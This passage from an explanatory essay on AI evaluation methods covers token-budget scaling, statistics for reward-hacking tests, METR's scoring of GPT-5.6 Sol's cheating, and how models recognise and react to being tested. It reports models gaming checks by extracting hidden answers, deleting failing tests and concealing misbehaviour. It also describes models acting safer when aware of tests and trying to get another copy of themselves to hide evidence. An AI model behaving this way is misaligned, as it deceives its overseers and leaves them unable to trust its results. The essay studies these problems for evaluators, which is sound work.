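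AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens adds about 22, but the last 5 of those points take 25 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, this pattern continued without a plateau.

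McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that the oldest and newest of five models plateaued on "The Last Ones". Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the skill to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. They also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets well above the usual ones.

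| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
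| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the benchmarks by how much extra tokens help, because the increases in budget differ so much. Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little beyond budgets that were already large, but AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two together between 1 and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the average gain was between one and two problems. The HealthBench result is clearer, since more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

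### What these curves leave out

A curve of this type can never fall, because a run that has solved a task counts as a success at every larger budget. So it can't show when more work makes the answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. When they scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it.

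Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Feedback suits a test of hacking skill, because a real attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It would be misleading in a test of medical advice, because a patient who receives twelve diagnoses can't tell which one is right.

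The budgets in these tests also cover everything the model reads and writes over the whole run, including its thinking, which had a separate limit of 16,000 tokens per call. The curves therefore show the value of a longer run, with more actions and more chances to correct mistakes. To measure what thinking contributes, an evaluator would have to vary the thinking budget while keeping the total limit fixed. The evaluator would also have to record the number of tokens used, since Kraishan found that it can differ greatly from the number requested.

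Testing at a fixed low reasoning budget allows comparisons between models and shows what someone with little money could do. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to test at high budgets and check that performance has stopped rising as the budget grows.

### Testing propensity at more than one budget

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested how reasoning effort affects reward hacking in eight settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. A program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, so the model could pass by inventing a summary of an article that didn't exist.

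On average across the settings, all six models with adjustable effort showed this behaviour more often at high effort than at low. If effort made no difference, all six would increase only one time in 64, but the models shared the same settings, so they aren't six independent tests. The error bars for low and high effort overlapped for three of the six. Every model also had at least one setting where higher effort reduced the behaviour. In a sales task, for example, the Claude models were less likely to record invalid sales when they thought more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to.

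The two Claude models gamed their tasks most, or tied for most, with no reasoning. An evaluator who compared only no reasoning with high effort could therefore miss the rise in gaming from low to high effort. Testing at least three levels of reasoning effort seems necessary, including the lowest and highest that users can select.

Each effort level also needs many runs. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test in 2 of 40 runs (5%) at low effort and 8 of 40 (20%) at high effort. The second rate is four times the first, but the 95% intervals overlap. Calculated by Wilson's method, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do, they run from 1.4% to 16.5% and from 10.5% to 34.8%.

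Overlapping intervals don't prove that effort has no effect. A better check is to calculate how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. If the ten deletions fell at random among the 80 runs, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8 would happen about 9% of the time. The experiment therefore gives some reason to suspect an effect but doesn't establish one.

The evaluator should choose the number of runs before starting. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates that the test should be able to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed at each effort level is approximately

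n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For rates of 5% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 72 runs at each level, and a slightly more careful formula gives about 75. With 40 runs at each level, the chance of detecting the difference is only about half. Rarer behaviour needs far more runs, with about 2,300 at each level to distinguish 1% from 2%. Seeing no deletions in 40 runs also doesn't show that the agent never deletes the test, since an agent that does so in 7% of runs will produce that result about one time in 20.

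These calculations treat the runs as independent samples from one scenario. Running that scenario 75 times at each effort level provides little evidence about how the agent behaves in others. The results were mixed across the eight settings, which is a reason to spread the runs over many scenarios. Every effort level should use the same scenarios, so that a difference between levels can't come from a different mix of tasks.

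### What counts as success

Capability scores can depend on propensity too, because an evaluator must decide how to treat runs where the agent cheated. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

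| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In a hypothetical set of 10 runs, an agent solves the task honestly in 3, cheats in 4 and fails in 3. Its success rate is 3/10 = 30% if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 = 50% if the runs with cheating are excluded, and 7/10 = 70% if cheating counts as success.

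METR normally uses the first rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This rule suits measuring how often the model does the work as asked, but it may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the runs out may overstate skill if the model mainly cheats on tasks it can't do. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing result by any means.

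METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Even the strictest rule depends on detecting the cheating, since a run with unnoticed cheating counts as an honest success.

A better way to measure the skill is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Sun and colleagues did by removing the official fixes from software projects. The rate of cheating in the original version is still worth reporting as a measure of the model's propensity to cheat. METR notes that this rate can depend on the exact wording of the instructions, so the evaluator should publish the instructions too.

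### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is another problem for tests of propensity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognizing a test, saying so in its reasoning trace, and acting on that recognition. Of these, only the statements are easy for evaluators to count.

Models can become much more likely during training to state that they are being tested. In one training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied, the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6%. A high rate can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

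A falling rate isn't necessarily good news, though. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI results for two successive versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests but mentioned them much less, so the low rate in the first row can't be treated as evidence that it couldn't tell. Opus 4.6 still may not have recognized the tests at the time, since the question used for the second row may have made it consider the possibility.

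Reasoning also makes it harder to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning and 12.7% without. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%. Reasoning may have helped the models notice signs of a test, or it may only have given them more room to mention what they would have noticed anyway.

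### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some evidence suggests that models look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. Bharadwaj summarizes a study by AISI and the company Goodfire in which newer open-weight models more often said they were being tested, and this inflated their measured safety. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Recognizing the test may have been restraining it, but those features may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

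Other results are weaker or less uniform. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing statements of test awareness changed open-weight reasoning models' answers little or not at all. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), changing the internal signal for awareness affected safety-related behaviour differently across models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only weak links between how well open models detect tests and how they behave in them. Evaluators therefore can't correct every model's score for test awareness in the same way.

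Suppose an agent mentions a test in 20 of 100 runs and behaves well in all 20. In the other 80, it takes an unwanted action 8 times. The rate of unwanted actions is 8% overall and 10% in runs without a mention. But if the agent silently recognized the test in 40 of those 80 runs and behaved well for that reason, its rate when it suspects nothing is 8/40, or 20%. We can't tell from the trace which figure is right. The scenarios may also have been less plausible in the runs with a mention, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of awareness.

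### Looking for unstated awareness

Internal measurements might fill this gap, but so far they are unreliable. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. Every model had at least one layer where the probe did clearly better than chance. But the probe's score for a prompt was barely related to whether the model then mentioned a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

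That figure looks worse than it is, because the models rarely mentioned tests. Even in Olmo3-32B, which mentioned them most often, about 94% of the responses showed no sign of test awareness, and with that many ties, a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.4. But in four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than that of a random direction in the activations. The probes may also partly detect differences in style between benchmark questions and everyday requests, which a model can represent without concluding that it is being tested.

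Donnelly and colleagues built a model to test methods for detecting when a model recognizes an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to leave any mention of the evaluation out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using ten probes and two other families of methods, none of which used information about what the sign meant. No method worked reliably.

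However, the sign is an imperfect label. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses it, the sign appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU's exam questions, 14.8% of responses to real users' prompts, and only 5.0% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The model seems mainly to have recognized exam questions, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether the methods could detect awareness in a realistic safety test.

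Removing a model's statements about being tested isn't a solution, because the model may still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, the difference in annotation rate was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

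Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize. Souly and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran them in a simulated environment. When models compared the simulated records with the real ones, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models could recognize the sabotage scenarios more easily because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if real tasks of that kind would arouse the same suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, to change its awareness of being tested directly and see whether its behaviour changes.

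### Using traces as evidence

A trace is most useful when an evaluator treats it as a source of claims to check. If an agent writes that it ran the tests and they passed, the evaluator can check that against the record of its commands. Claims about the agent's reasons need an experiment, because the record shows only what the agent did.

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and writes that the test was out of date. If that was the reason, the agent would keep the test when the project's notes say it is current, and would delete an outdated test even if it passes. If the agent deletes failing tests whatever the notes say, and leaves outdated tests that pass, the stated reason is probably wrong, and a better explanation is that the agent wanted a passing result. The evaluator should change the scenario in ways that make the competing explanations predict different actions, and run each version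 enough times to see the difference.

An evaluator also has to disclose which traces were available. Souly and colleagues state that they had full traces for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. *Propensity Inference* (2026) limited its analysis of stated awareness to models whose reasoning the researchers could consistently read, because they often had only summaries or no reasoning.

Reasoning traces have exposed serious misbehaviour, which is one reason to rely on them. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and found that the model's undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt. METR finds this somewhat reassuring because monitoring that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. It also credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.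 Another reason to rely on traces is that an agent with a complicated plan usually has to write much of it down.

However, hint tests show that models often leave simple influences on their answers out of their reasoning traces, and OpenAI expects traces to become less informative as models improve. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If later models appear to misbehave much less, METR would be concerned that they had learned to evade detection.

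A clean trace, meaning one that shows no bad intentions, is stronger evidence of safety if bad intentions usually appear in traces when a model has them. Suppose that 10% of runs involve a hidden aim, that the trace reveals it in 70% of those, and that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean trace, the chance of a hidden aim is 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%. If the trace reveals the aim only 20% of the time, the chance is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%. Nobody has a good estimate of how often frontier models' traces reveal simple hidden aims. A plan to deceive in a trace is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean trace is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially when the behaviour in question takes little thought.

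### What an evaluation report should state

- The exact model version, its tools and instructions, and any feedback it received on its answers.
- The thinking setting, the total token limit and the tokens actually used, with a curve if success was still rising at the limit.
- The number of scenarios, the number of runs at each effort level, and the counts and intervals behind every percentage.
- What counted as success, how the evaluators looked for cheating, and the score under other reasonable rules.
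- How often the model mentioned a test, how well it could identify one when asked, and how realistic the scenarios were.
- Whether the evaluators read full traces, summaries or neither, and which stated reasons they tested.
- Whether the developer could review or block the report, as OpenAI could with parts of METR's.
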